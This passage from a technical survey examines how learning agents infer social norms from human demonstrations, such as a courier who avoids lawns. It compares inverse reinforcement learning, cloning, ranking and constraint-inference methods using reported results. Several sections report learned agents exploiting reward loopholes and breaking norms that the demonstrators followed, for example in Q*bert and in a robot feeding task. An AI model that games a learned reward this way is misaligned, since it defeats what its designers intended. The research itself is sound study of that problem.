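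The last row of the table shows the danger of applying the formula to one norm at a time. With c at 200, the robot should go round before it has seen anyone do so. It should then avoid every other action that has a 1% chance of being as serious. Each precaution slows the robot only a little, but a robot that takes thousands of them will get very little done.

False norms can also spread. In another experiment in the orchard, three agents started with no norms, tried some out and learned from watching each other. They converged on shared norms, many of which had no function, such as a ban on moving while facing east. Each agent treated the others' compliance as evidence that a norm existed. A robot that wrongly stays off the grass could teach the next robot to do the same. It is also unlikely to discover its mistake, because nobody objects to a needless detour.

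### Choosing which demonstrations to collect

If the researcher can choose where the courier delivers, most of the hundred deliveries are unnecessary. The norm applies as often in five deliveries to addresses directly across a lawn as in a hundred to addresses chosen at random. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that the risky situations where an AI system most needs to be reliable may be rare in ordinary recordings.

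*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) applies this idea to forbidden regions. Its learner maintains a probabilistic map of where the region's boundary might be and finds the point on the boundary where the map is most uncertain. It then picks a start and a goal for which the shortest permitted path should touch the boundary at that point. A demonstrator supplies the path, the learner updates the map, and the process repeats. In the courier example, this would mean choosing deliveries on which the norm forces a detour.

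The researchers compared this with choosing starts and goals at random, and measured how often each learner misclassified a location as forbidden or allowed:

| Simulated demonstrator | Errors with chosen demonstrations | Errors with random ones |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled vehicle, first region | 0.04% | 2.12% |
| Wheeled vehicle, second region | 0% | 0.88% |
| Wheeled vehicle, third region | 0.44% | 5.08% |
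| Quadcopter | 0.81% | 5.77% |

The advantage was smaller in some other tests. For one region and a simpler vehicle, errors fell only from 3.1% to 2.4%. Qiu and colleagues report the gain in accuracy, not in demonstrations saved. Their constraints were obstacles, and their demonstrators took paths that no small change could improve, so a single detour was strong evidence of an obstacle. A courier who sometimes errs would have to repeat each chosen delivery several times to provide similarly strong evidence.

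*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that a learner can need fewer demonstrations when it chooses where they take place, though it was learning rewards rather than norms. The learner chose which of 100 random mazes the demonstrator should walk through. With 20 demonstrations, it did as well as a learner that cycled through the mazes did with 100. Choosing made no difference in a separate test where every environment was equally informative.

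The learner often picked mazes in which the demonstrator couldn't reach any goal. With nothing to gain, the demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that no ordinary square was better than another. The same approach could help a learner detect norms. If a courier with no parcel to deliver walks around but stays off the grass, saving time can't explain the avoidance, and each choice between grass and pavement can provide up to 0.69 nats of evidence.

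A poor rule for choosing where to request demonstrations can be worse than none. One earlier method requests them wherever the demonstrator's next action is hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on a grid with an inescapable "jail" square. All actions in the jail are equally useless, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses among them at random. The method requested every demonstration from the jail and learned nothing. The learner found the best behaviour within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs when it used either of two rules that estimate how much each demonstration would teach it.

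Even choosing queries well can't make a low-stakes norm easy to detect. Bajgar and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much information the best available query provides while the learner may still be making serious mistakes. The bound is proportional to (1 − exp(−βx))², where x is the smallest loss per decision that the learner has to detect. When βx is small, making the loss ten times smaller cuts the guaranteed information about a hundredfold. The low-stakes version of the courier's soft norm would still take about 940 deliveries on average to detect, even if every delivery went past a lawn.

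## How the learned agent comes to break the norm

Researchers usually infer a reward so that an agent can act on it. The minutes-only model had no feature for lawns and treated 20% of the courier's choices as errors. An agent that maximises the inferred reward takes the faster route every time, so it crosses every lawn, although the courier never crossed one. The 20% error rate does not affect this agent's choices, because the best route is the same for every positive β.

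The agent could instead sample its choices from the fitted model, errors included. It would then cross 80% of the lawns and needlessly take the slower route on 20% of ordinary streets. The table shows 100 choices, 20 of them at lawns. The last column assumes a penalty of 1 for each extra minute and 2 for each crossing.

| | Lawns crossed (of 20) | Needless detours (of 80) | Extra minutes | True reward |
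|---|---|---|---|---|
| The courier | 0 | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| Agent that maximises the inferred reward | 20 | 0 | 0 | −40 |
| Agent that samples from the fitted model | 16 | 16 | 20 | −52 |

The maximising agent outperforms the courier by 20 minutes under the inferred reward, so a test that used this reward would show an improvement. The sampling agent has the lowest true reward. An agent that sampled with β = 3 instead of the fitted 1.39 would cross 95% of lawns, so violations become more common when an agent pursues the inferred reward more reliably.

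A small change in the record can reverse the maximising agent's behaviour. If 60% of the courier's choices involved a lawn, the courier would take the slower route 60% of the time, and the fitted weight on minutes would change sign. The agent would then stay off the grass, but its false preference for long walks would also make it take the slower route on every ordinary street.

Maximising is right if the departures are slips. If the courier had missed the 20 turnings by mistake, the agent would save 20 minutes and break no rule.

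### Copying the behaviour directly

*Behavioural cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation, without inferring a reward. If the policy's input includes lawns, it learns to go round them without representing any rule about grass. This depends on the input, because a policy that received only the two walking times would take the slower route 20% of the time everywhere, just like the minutes-only model.

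Cloning can work for robots that move among people. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) describes a robot trained to copy SCAND, a collection of human demonstrations of robot navigation. In tests with a person standing in its path and a person walking towards it, participants rated it safer and more socially compliant than a standard planner (p < 0.001 for both), which wasn't designed for social compliance. By contrast, *Ratatouille* (2025) says that imitation implicitly captures the expert's social norms, but reports that plain cloning produced poor navigation until the researchers made careful design changes.

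A cloned policy is trained on the states that demonstrators visited, not those it reaches through its own mistakes, as *Physical AI* (2026) explains. If a cloned courier has a 1% chance per step of straying somewhere unfamiliar, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. If it ends up in the middle of a lawn, its data contain no example of how to get off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert's actions are no harder to predict than in an ordinary learning problem. In some settings the error doesn't grow with length, according to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), which proposes that a policy abstain when conditions differ too much from its training.

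Rare occasions cause trouble for clones too. *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation* (2023) reports that ordinary planners with no social training matched the human demonstrations in up to 80% of SCAND scenarios, so much of the data gives a clone little to learn about manners. *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in cloned driving policies. Training averages the error over all frames, and most frames show steady cruising, so braking for a red light contributes little. The baseline overshot the stop line at 7.3% of red lights. Giving more weight to braking and pulling away, and training the network to predict the state of the light and the stop line, reduced this to 6.8%, but unnecessary stops at green lights rose from 3.2% to 3.9%.

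A policy can also imitate well on average but still break rules. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) expressed parts of the UK Highway Code as logical checks on speed, following distance and priority. On simulated driving data, a policy trained by imitation passed 92.9% of the checks. Further training that rewarded passing them raised this to 97.6%.

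### Demonstrators with different levels of skill

Cloning also copies genuine mistakes. Researchers have therefore developed methods meant to outperform a weak demonstrator, and each needs a way to identify which parts of the behaviour to discard. None of the experiments below included a norm, so the claims about norm-followers are inferences from applying each method to the courier.

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, prove that standard maximum entropy IRL, applied to a mixed group as if it were one expert, performs only as well as the group's average. Their method, IRLEED, gives demonstrator i a personal reward with weights θ + ε_i, where θ is the true reward that everyone shares and ε_i is that person's bias. The size of ε_i reflects the person's *accuracy*, and a separate β_i represents their *precision*. The algorithm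 works as follows:

1. Start with guesses for θ and for every ε_i and β_i.
2. Calculate how each demonstrator would behave under the current guesses.
3. For each demonstrator, subtract the predicted feature averages from the observed ones to get a gap, g_i.
4. Move θ in the direction of the sum of β_i g_i over all demonstrators, and move each ε_i in the direction of β_i g_i.
5. Lower β_i if the predicted behaviour earns more than the real behaviour under that person's estimated reward, and raise it if it earns less.
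6. Repeat until the estimates settle, then plan with θ alone.

In grid worlds with five simulated demonstrators, IRLEED's policy performed 30.3% better on average than that of maximum entropy IRL. The advantage was greatest when demonstrators acted precisely on biased rewards. In a simulated moon landing with imprecise and biased demonstrators, and with no further practice in the simulator, IRLEED scored 1.34 times as much as the best demonstrator, while the method it extends scored 0.81 times as much. With good demonstrators, the two methods scored nearly the same.

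Whether IRLEED keeps a norm depends on how many demonstrators follow it. Suppose five couriers all have β = 1, and the features are minutes and lawn crossings. Those who follow the norm have a penalty of 2 per crossing, and the others have none. Many combinations of the shared weights θ and personal biases ε_i fit equally well, so Beliaev and Pedarsani's practical version adds a penalty on large biases. If that penalty is the sum of squared biases, the shared weight on crossings is the average of the five couriers' weights. With three followers, the average is −1.2, and the agent goes round a lawn when the detour adds one minute. With two, it is −0.8, and the agent crosses. IRLEED would therefore keep a norm that most demonstrators follow but treat a minority's norm as a personal bias. It could lose a duty that applies only to cleaners or only to couriers in uniform.

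The experiments show little about how IRLEED handles shared departures. In the grid worlds, Beliaev and Pedarsani drew each person's bias independently around zero, so the biases tended to cancel out, whereas people who share a norm all depart in the same direction. By the same logic, IRLEED would also keep a mistake that everybody makes.

The outcome is worse if the features omit lawn crossings. A courier who crosses every lawn then looks perfectly precise, while one who follows the norm looks careless. Step 4 gives more weight to demonstrators with a high β_i, so the learner treats the courier who breaks the norm as the better expert.

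A newer method shows more clearly what outside information such a learner needs. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) assume that every demonstrator mixes the same two policies, one optimal and one not, in different proportions. Their algorithm learns to guess which demonstrator produced each action and uses those guesses to separate the two policies. But it can label the bad policy optimal, so an expert checks the labels of five actions, though checking one worked about as well.

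If the two policies differed only in whether they crossed lawns, the expert's answer would determine which one the agent copied. An expert who considered only delivery times would choose the policy that crossed them.

### Learning from rankings

An earlier approach has somebody rank the demonstrations. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which has three steps:

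1. Rank the demonstrations from worst to best.
2. Take pairs of excerpts from them and train a neural network to give the excerpt from the better demonstration the higher total reward. The probability of each ranking follows the Boltzmann-rational formula for two options.
3. Train an agent by reinforcement learning to maximise the network's reward.

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games and more than doubled its score in four. In the eighth game, Hero, it scored 0, compared with the best demonstration's 13,235. In Q\*bert it scored about 32,000, compared with 800 for the best demonstration, by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a tactic that none of the demonstrations used.

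If someone ranks couriers by delivery time and some of them cross lawns, those couriers will tend to rank highest and the agent will learn to cross. If the ranker treats crossing as a serious fault, the agent will learn not to cross. But if every courier stays off the lawns, the rankings contain no direct information about crossing, even if the ranker cares about lawns. The network has learned that quicker deliveries are better, so it will tend to favor crossing, which is quicker still.

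T-REX therefore needs at least one violation in the data and a ranker who penalises it. In one test, Brown and colleagues told online workers the aim of each game and asked which player had performed better, a question that concerns only the task. They also tried ranking demonstrations by when a learning agent had produced them, assuming that later ones were better. Ranking by time could work well for a courier who is new to the neighbourhood and crosses lawns until they learn the custom.

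D-REX, from Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removes the human ranker:

1. Clone the demonstrator.
2. Run the clone at several noise levels, replacing a set fraction of its actions with random ones.
3. Rank the runs by noise, with the least noisy at the top.
4. Learn a reward from this ranking with T-REX, and train an agent to maximise it.

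The agent outperformed the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. In Q\*bert it exploited a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points.

D-REX treats whatever becomes more common with noise as bad, which works well when the demonstrator follows a norm. A noisy clone of the courier sometimes crosses lawns and sometimes takes slow streets, and at each choice the two mistakes are equally likely. The reward that best predicts the ranking therefore penalizes both mistakes equally. A slow street takes one extra minute, so crossing a lawn must also come out one minute worse than going round it. Since crossing saves a minute, the penalty for crossing must be equivalent to two minutes.

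An agent with this reward would stay off the courier's lawns, and would also correct any turnings the courier occasionally missed elsewhere. But the penalty for crossing a lawn is calculated from the noise, not from how strongly people feel about the grass. The agent would cross any lawn where the detour took three minutes, and would cross all of them if the reward network couldn't distinguish grass from pavement.

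Later work found that learned rewards of this kind can fail when an agent optimises them. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward networks on more than 50,000 comparisons for each of three simulated tasks:

| Task | Comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
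|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly every example showed the spoon approaching from the front. The network learned to reward movement in that direction, so the robot tried to carry the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head, an area the examples barely covered. If every courier avoids a lawn, examples of their routes will barely cover the lawn either.

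Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (May 2026) proved in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that learning from rankings and maximum entropy IRL with a separate β for each person can both keep a fixed error, even on data from which their method comes arbitrarily close to the right set of rewards. Their method requires a declared limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour, and keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

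Under a reward of −1 per minute and nothing else, the courier loses an average of 0.2 per choice. A declared limit of 0.1 would rule this reward out, and the learner could infer that something besides time matters. But this works only if whoever sets the limit counts norm-following as good behaviour. A manager who compared the courier's times with the fastest possible ones would declare a limit of 0.2, which would not rule out the minutes-only reward.

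### Demonstrators held back by their controls

Some demonstrators are skilled but work with clumsy equipment. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, study people who steer a robot arm with a joystick that moves it along only one axis at a time. Their method, LfCD-GRIP, ignores the person's actions and learns how close each state is to the goal:

1. Train a network on the demonstrations to give each state a value that is 1 at the goal and shrinks by a constant factor for every step before it.
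2. Let the robot try the task and record where it goes.
3. Run the network several times on each new state with random parts switched off. If its answers vary no more than they do on demonstrated states, treat the state as reliable.
4. Where the robot's path leaves one reliable state and later reaches another, fill in the states between them with smoothly changing values. Give the remaining new states a value of 0. (Early in training, the method often sets the filled-in values to 0 as well, to avoid trusting them too soon.)
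5. Reward each move by the increase in value, update the robot's policy and the network, and return to step 2.

On the real arm, the robot picked up a cube in 12 seconds, compared with 100 for a clone. In a simulated maze where the demonstrator could accelerate at only a tenth of full strength, the learned agent took about 103 steps, compared with the demonstrator's 264. The agent succeeded every time, always using actions outside the demonstrator's range.

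The simplest experiment closely resembles the example of the courier and the lawn. A demonstrator who could move only horizontally and vertically walked along two sides of a square grid in 32 steps. The robot could also move diagonally, so its shortest route took 24 steps. With LfCD-GRIP, the robot cut across the middle in 25.2 steps on average, while it took more than 32 with every other method tested.

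The method would probably do the same with the courier. The pavement at either end of the lawn appears in the demonstrations, so those states are reliable. No demonstration crosses the lawn, and the method treats this as a gap in the data. Once the robot happens to walk across the grass from one end to the other, step 4 gives the grass intermediate values. The total increase in value is the same by either route, but the robot discounts later rewards, and crossing the grass brings the increase sooner.

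That interpretation is right for the joystick, which couldn't move the arm diagonally, but nothing physically stopped the courier from stepping onto the grass. A record of the actions available to the demonstrator would help distinguish the two cases. LfCD-GRIP doesn't use one, and Li and colleagues allow the demonstrator's limits to be unknown.

Even a list of the actions available to the demonstrator would not settle every case. Li and colleagues include safety constraints among the limits that can restrict a demonstrator. In one simulated task, they restricted the demonstrator to a twentieth of the robot's range of movement, to imitate controls that people limit for safety and reliability. The demonstrator could not have moved faster, so this limit would look the same in the list as one imposed by the joystick. If somebody had set the limit to protect people near the arm, the robot would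 need to know that before it learned to move faster.

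## Giving the norm its own place in the model

The robot that learned from joystick users treated ground that nobody had crossed as a gap in the data. Constraint inference instead assumes that if crossing would have increased the reward and nobody crossed, something probably forbids it. The learner holds the task reward fixed and searches only for what to forbid, so it no longer has to model norm-following as carelessness or a preference for longer routes.

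Holding the reward fixed is a strong assumption. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations, so researchers usually treat the reward as observed to reduce the number of possible explanations. That is reasonable for a courier, who presumably wants to arrive soon. If the demonstrator were out for a stroll, a learner that assumed haste would wrongly infer that the short cuts they didn't take were forbidden.

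### The likeliest paths that nobody took

Scobee and Sastry give the learner a map, a task reward and a list of candidate constraints. Each candidate forbids one state (a square of the map), one action (such as moving diagonally) or one feature (such as green squares). The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with no constraints.
2. For each candidate, calculate the proportion p of trajectories that would break it if the demonstrators were ignoring it.
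3. Discard every candidate that any demonstration breaks, and add the remaining one with the highest p.
4. Recalculate the proportions with that constraint in force, and repeat until the next constraint would improve the fit by no more than a set threshold.

Removing the forbidden trajectories shrinks the sum Z to (1 − p)Z, so each compliant demonstration provides −ln(1 − p) nats of evidence for the constraint. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability from trajectories that the learner expected but didn't see.

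Apart from its size, the record affects this calculation only by ruling candidates out. The courier's good choices elsewhere in town, which did so much to establish competence when the learner was estimating β, add nothing here, because the designer has already fixed β. Scobee and Sastry absorb it into the units of the reward. If the assumed β is too low, the learner expects little traffic across the lawn in the first place and finds its absence unremarkable. With one short cut, twenty detours that each take a minute longer, and prior odds of 1 to 100:

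| β | Expected to cross without a norm (p) | Evidence from one detour | Detours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.70 nats | 7 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.13 nats | 37 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.05 nats | 86 |

So giving the norm a separate place in the model doesn't stop random error from competing with it as an explanation. Scobee and Sastry's stopping threshold makes this worse in the last row. They used 0.1 nats per demonstration, so a constraint qualifies only if the learner expected more than about 9.5% of trajectories to break it. At β = 0.1, the ban on crossing the lawn would never qualify, even if every delivery passed the lawn and the courier always went round.

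Adding constraints one at a time avoids one fault of the newcomer in the simulated orchard, which counted the same evidence towards several overlapping norms. Once the learner has banned all lawns, a ban on large lawns removes no further trajectories, so no evidence counts towards it. The learner also tends to choose the broader ban first, since it removes at least as many trajectories as the narrower one. The greedy search may miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that after i steps, the constraints found cover at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i of the probability that the best i constraints would cover. This guaranteed share is 70% for three constraints and never falls below 63%.

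### Grids and walkers

Scobee and Sastry's learner used 100 demonstrations on a 9-by-9 grid to find first a forbidden colour, then a forbidden action and then forbidden squares. As described earlier, it missed the ban on moving up and to the left, an omission that matters little as long as the task stays the same. But an agent that later had to travel the other way would lack that constraint.

They also measured what share of the inferred constraints were false, averaging over ten sets of demonstrations for each setting. The share fell as the number of demonstrations grew, presumably because every new path rules out candidates. Lowering the threshold raised the share. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the constraints reproduced the observed behaviour closely, but many were false. A threshold of 0.1 gave few false constraints once there were enough demonstrations.

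The second test used recordings of 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot squares and learned the task reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty. A researcher could obtain a "known" reward in the same way from couriers recorded before a custom took hold, if such recordings exist. The method found the obstacle in the middle but also banned three empty squares. It left some of the obstacle's own squares unbanned, although the bans it did find made people unlikely to reach them. A lower threshold would have banned more of the obstacle's squares, but probably more empty squares too.

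### One step on the grass

Step 3 is the weakest point of the method, because a single violation rules out a hard constraint. Scobee and Sastry warn that the learner may then infer a less restrictive set of constraints. For example, if the courier once cut across a corner of the lawn, the learner might ban only the squares the courier didn't touch.

Some violations are accidents, and McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extended the method to cover them. Their version uses action-by-action probabilities and replaces each ban on a state with a *chance constraint*, which permits an action only if its probability of leading to the forbidden state is at most ψ. The value of ψ ranges from 0, a strict ban, to 1, no ban. The learner chooses the lowest ψ that permits everything the demonstrators did, so it infers both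 what they avoid and how much risk they accept.

In the simulated grid, a move goes as intended 90% of the time and otherwise goes in one of the other seven directions. Someone who walks beside a forbidden square has about a 1.4% chance of slipping into it, and the learner can allow for that without giving up the constraint. A deliberate step onto the square has a 90% chance of success, so the learner would have to raise ψ to 0.9 to allow for it. The constraint would then exclude nothing, because no move in the grid is more certain than that. The method can therefore allow for accidental violations, but not for even one deliberate violation. In the test, with 100 demonstrations and ψ fixed at 0.25, the fifth constraint the learner added was real, but the sixth was false and lay on the edge of the area that the demonstrations covered.

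### Penalties instead of bans

Glazier and colleagues allow bad choices too, because their constraints are finite penalties. Their method, MESC-IRL, fits the penalties the way maximum entropy IRL fits its weights, but keeps the task weights fixed. The penalties are therefore in the same units as the task reward, so a learner can infer, for example, that crossing a lawn is as bad as losing two minutes.

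If ordinary IRL can infer constraints, they may not need separate treatment in the model. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* raises that question for constraint inference in general. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a reason to keep task and constraint apart: when experts do a task imperfectly, it may be better to learn only what they do for safety. For example, a slow but considerate courier is worth copying for their consideration but not their pace.

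Separate penalties are also easier to reuse in a new environment. Glazier and colleagues taught a learner the penalties on one grid, then rearranged the coloured and forbidden squares and changed the start and goal. They compared learners given 50 demonstrations on the new grid. On average over 50 grids, the learner that started from the old penalties earned more reward and matched the demonstrators more closely than one that started from scratch.

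To compare their method with hard constraints, they convert each penalty into a probability that the feature is forbidden:

probability = 1/(1 + exp(−(penalty − σ)/σ)),

where σ is a typical spread of the rewards in the environment. A penalty equal to σ gives 50%, and a penalty of zero gives 27%. This is not the probability of a norm in the sense of the earlier sections. It depends on the estimated size of the penalty and not on how many observations support the estimate, so a mild norm with overwhelming evidence would still score low.

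When Glazier and colleagues counted everything above 60% as forbidden, their method fitted Scobee and Sastry's grid about as well as the original method did. On random grids with soft constraints, it almost never added a false constraint. They didn't count missed constraints, reasonably, because the demonstrations may contain no information about squares nobody would visit. But a learner that never inferred any constraints would also add no false ones. The method's predicted paths stayed close to the demonstrated ones, which is better evidence that it finds real constraints. Even so, the penalty of 50 makes the norms nearly hard, so the grids don't test a norm that people knowingly trade off against their own convenience.

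Liu and colleagues use "soft" in another sense, to mean that the person may break the rule now and then as long as the expected total stays under a limit. In a fixed environment, some penalty per violation leads to the same behaviour as the limit, but the size of that penalty changes with the surroundings. A courier who allows herself one crossing a day will use it on the lawn where it saves the most time. If she moves to a district with longer detours, she will still cross once a day, while a courier with a fixed penalty of two minutes will cross much more often. Demonstrations from one district aren't enough to distinguish the two kinds of courier.

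### Whether noise absorbs the norm again

Once a model tolerates violations, the norm and random error predict some of the same behaviour. Suppose people who follow the norm still cross a share v of the lawns they meet, and people without the norm would cross a share p. If the learner knows both shares, each delivery provides on average

v·ln(v/p) + (1 − v)·ln((1 − v)/(1 − p))

nats of evidence for the norm when the norm is real. This falls to zero when v equals p. For a single lawn with Δ = 1:

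| Lawns crossed despite the norm | Evidence per delivery, β = 1 | Evidence per delivery, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.31 | 0.74 |
| 5% | 1.06 | 0.54 |
| 27% | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.12 | 0.001 |

A learner can allow for rare violations without losing much evidence. With β = 1, a learner that expects the norm to fail 5% of the time keeps four-fifths of the evidence, and one crossing no longer rules out the norm. But if half of the crossings still happen and the learner assumes β = 0.1, it needs about 3,700 deliveries to overcome prior odds of 1 to 100, so in practice it again can't distinguish the norm from noise.

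Assigning a probability to each constraint at least preserves weak evidence. *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar) infers a distribution over constraints instead of a single best set, and its method accepts suboptimal demonstrations, random environments and incomplete trajectories. It can even use isolated observations of what someone did in one situation, such as a camera's view of a single street corner. The method is computationally demanding because the learner has to evaluate many combinations of constraints. A later version, *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022), infers constraints separately in parts of the environment and then combines them.

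The method in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) adds information about severity. The learner receives groups of demonstrations ranked by preference, with a *margin* that specifies how much better each group is than the next. A courier's route across a lawn and a route along a slow street could both rank below a perfect delivery, with a much larger margin for the lawn route. In experiments, this method recovered constraints more accurately and efficiently than earlier methods. However, the ranking has to come from someone who already knows a good deal about the norm.

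### Norms as logical formulas

None of these methods can express a rule that depends on the past unless the state already records the relevant event, as in the consent experiment. *Linear temporal logic* can, by combining simple statements, such as "the robot is giving care", with operators for time: G (always), F (at some point), X (at the next step) and U (until). The ban on walking on lawns is G ¬lawn. Part of the consent rule, that care must continue from consent until withdrawal, is G(consent → (care U withdrawn)).

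In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) start from a list of such formulas and learn how much the demonstrator cares about each. They measure a violation by the smallest number of time steps that must be deleted from the record for the rest to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less, so three steps on the grass are worse than one. The total penalty is a weighted sum over the norms, and the learner adjusts the weights until a Boltzmann-rational agent that tries to keep this penalty low behaves like the demonstrator. There is no separate task reward. In their 3-by-3 test grid, even the agent's goal of staying in a good cell is a formula, G goodCell, which competes with G ¬badCell.

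Weights allow the model to represent a demonstrator who breaks one norm to respect another, which a list of hard bans can't do. But single violations remain a problem, though a milder one, because the learner assumes that any action the demonstrator took at least once in a situation is permissible, and treats all such actions as equally frequent. A courier who crossed once in twenty deliveries would be treated as one who crosses half the time.

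Computation is the larger obstacle. To check a formula while planning, the agent needs a small automaton that tracks the formula's progress, and the planner must consider every combination of environment and automaton states. With ten norms whose automata have two states each, every square of the map becomes up to 1,024 planning states. At each step the agent also chooses which of the ten norms to suspend, from 1,024 possible combinations.

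Searching for the formulas is even harder than working with known ones. With five basic statements and the operators Kasenberg and Scheutz use, there are 149,120 ways to write a formula of six symbols, the length of the partial consent rule above, and about 1.6 million ways to write one of seven. Many are equivalent or absurd, but the learner still has to discard them. Kasenberg and Scheutz's earlier method, from 2017, used genetic programming, which mutates and recombines promising formulas instead of trying them all. It also assumed that a single formula drove all of the demonstrator's behaviour.

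### From lists of squares to neural networks

Listing candidate constraints works for a small grid but not for a robot with continuous joint angles. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, divided the motion of simulated pendulums into cells so that they could still list the candidates. They identified the most likely constraints even from demonstrations that covered little of the space. A grid becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows, so Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with a neural network that estimates whether an action in a given state is permitted. They repeatedly trained an agent to earn task reward under the current constraints, compared its behaviour with the demonstrations, and adjusted the network to forbid more of what the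 agent did and the demonstrators didn't.

Anwar and colleagues introduce their method with an example in which two bridges lead to a goal and a lion is on the shorter one. The simulator contains no lion, but the expert takes the longer bridge, so the learner infers a constraint against using the shorter one, but not the reason for it. This constraint keeps the agent alive, but the learner would infer the same one if the shorter bridge were private and people crossed it only by invitation. The method is restricted to hard constraints, and the network is penalised for forbidding too much.

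Most of these methods assume that all the demonstrators want the same thing. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, published in May, drop that assumption. Their method, MOCI, receives a shuffled set of 20 paths, ten from a simulated walker who likes grass and ten from one who likes rocks, without labels. Neither walker can enter water. The learner repeats three steps:

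1. Estimate the probability that each path came from each type of walker.
2. Update each type's preferences, giving more weight to the paths that probably belong to it.
3. Among the squares that no path visited, forbid the one whose removal most increases the probability of all the paths, and continue until the gain falls below a threshold.

This comes close to the distinction between norms and tastes. MOCI attributes differences between people to their preferences and treats what everyone avoids as a shared constraint. It recovered both the preferences and the water. Over 50 sets of demonstrations, it found 95.5% of the forbidden squares, and 87% of the squares it forbade were real constraints. Most of the other 13% were presumably squares that neither walker had reason to visit, which is the cause Shah and colleagues identify in their illustrated example. The learner can't ban a square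 that anyone has stepped on, so it can't learn a norm that even one demonstrator breaks once.

The evidence that separating preferences helps is weaker than MOCI's comparison with two earlier methods suggests. MOCI's average squared error was 0.027, against 0.25 and 0.36 for those methods. But when Shah and colleagues made it explain all the paths with a single preference, the error was also 0.027, compared with 0.023 for two preferences. Both walkers disliked water and were also unable to enter it, so the test couldn't show whether MOCI would distinguish a shared ban from a shared dislike.

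### Avoiding the unfamiliar, or trusting the expert completely

SafeQIL, the method in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (February 2026), trains a network to classify whether a state resembles those in the demonstrations, without trying to identify the constraint itself. When a state doesn't resemble them, the method adds a penalty and discourages the agent from valuing it above a similar demonstrated state. The agent would then value the middle of the lawn no more than the nearby pavement, however much time crossing saved. It can still pass through unfamiliar states and learn to return to familiar ones.

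The researchers recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. They compared SafeQIL with Anwar and colleagues' method (ICRL), a variant that infers a distribution over constraints (VICRL), and an agent with no safety training. The table gives the average safety cost per episode, using the safer of two ICRL settings:

| Task | No safety training | ICRL | VICRL | SafeQIL | Humans |
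|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 49 | 43 | 63 | 34 | 0 |
| Circling within a boundary | 392 | 34 | 5 | 29 | 0 |
| Pressing buttons | 299 | 146 | 35 | 70 | 0 |
| Pushing an object | 245 | 179 | 56 | 57 | 0 |

SafeQIL was safer than ICRL on every task, but no method came near the humans on all four. Every agent that learned from the humans broke constraints, which the humans never did. On the last two tasks SafeQIL also performed poorly, with rewards of −3.8 and −0.6 compared with the humans' 14.1 and 7.5. Because SafeQIL produces no explicit constraint, nobody can inspect what it learned about the lawn or apply that rule in another town.

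Other recent work goes back to naming constraints, but relies heavily on the demonstrator's competence. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) introduced a method called CF-KKT in October. The method first learns from the demonstrations how actions change the state. It then makes small random changes to short stretches of the demonstrated behaviour and predicts where they would lead and how much reward they would earn, including later reward. If an altered path would have earned more, the learner treats it as an example of forbidden behaviour. A neural network learns the constraint from these examples and the real demonstrations.

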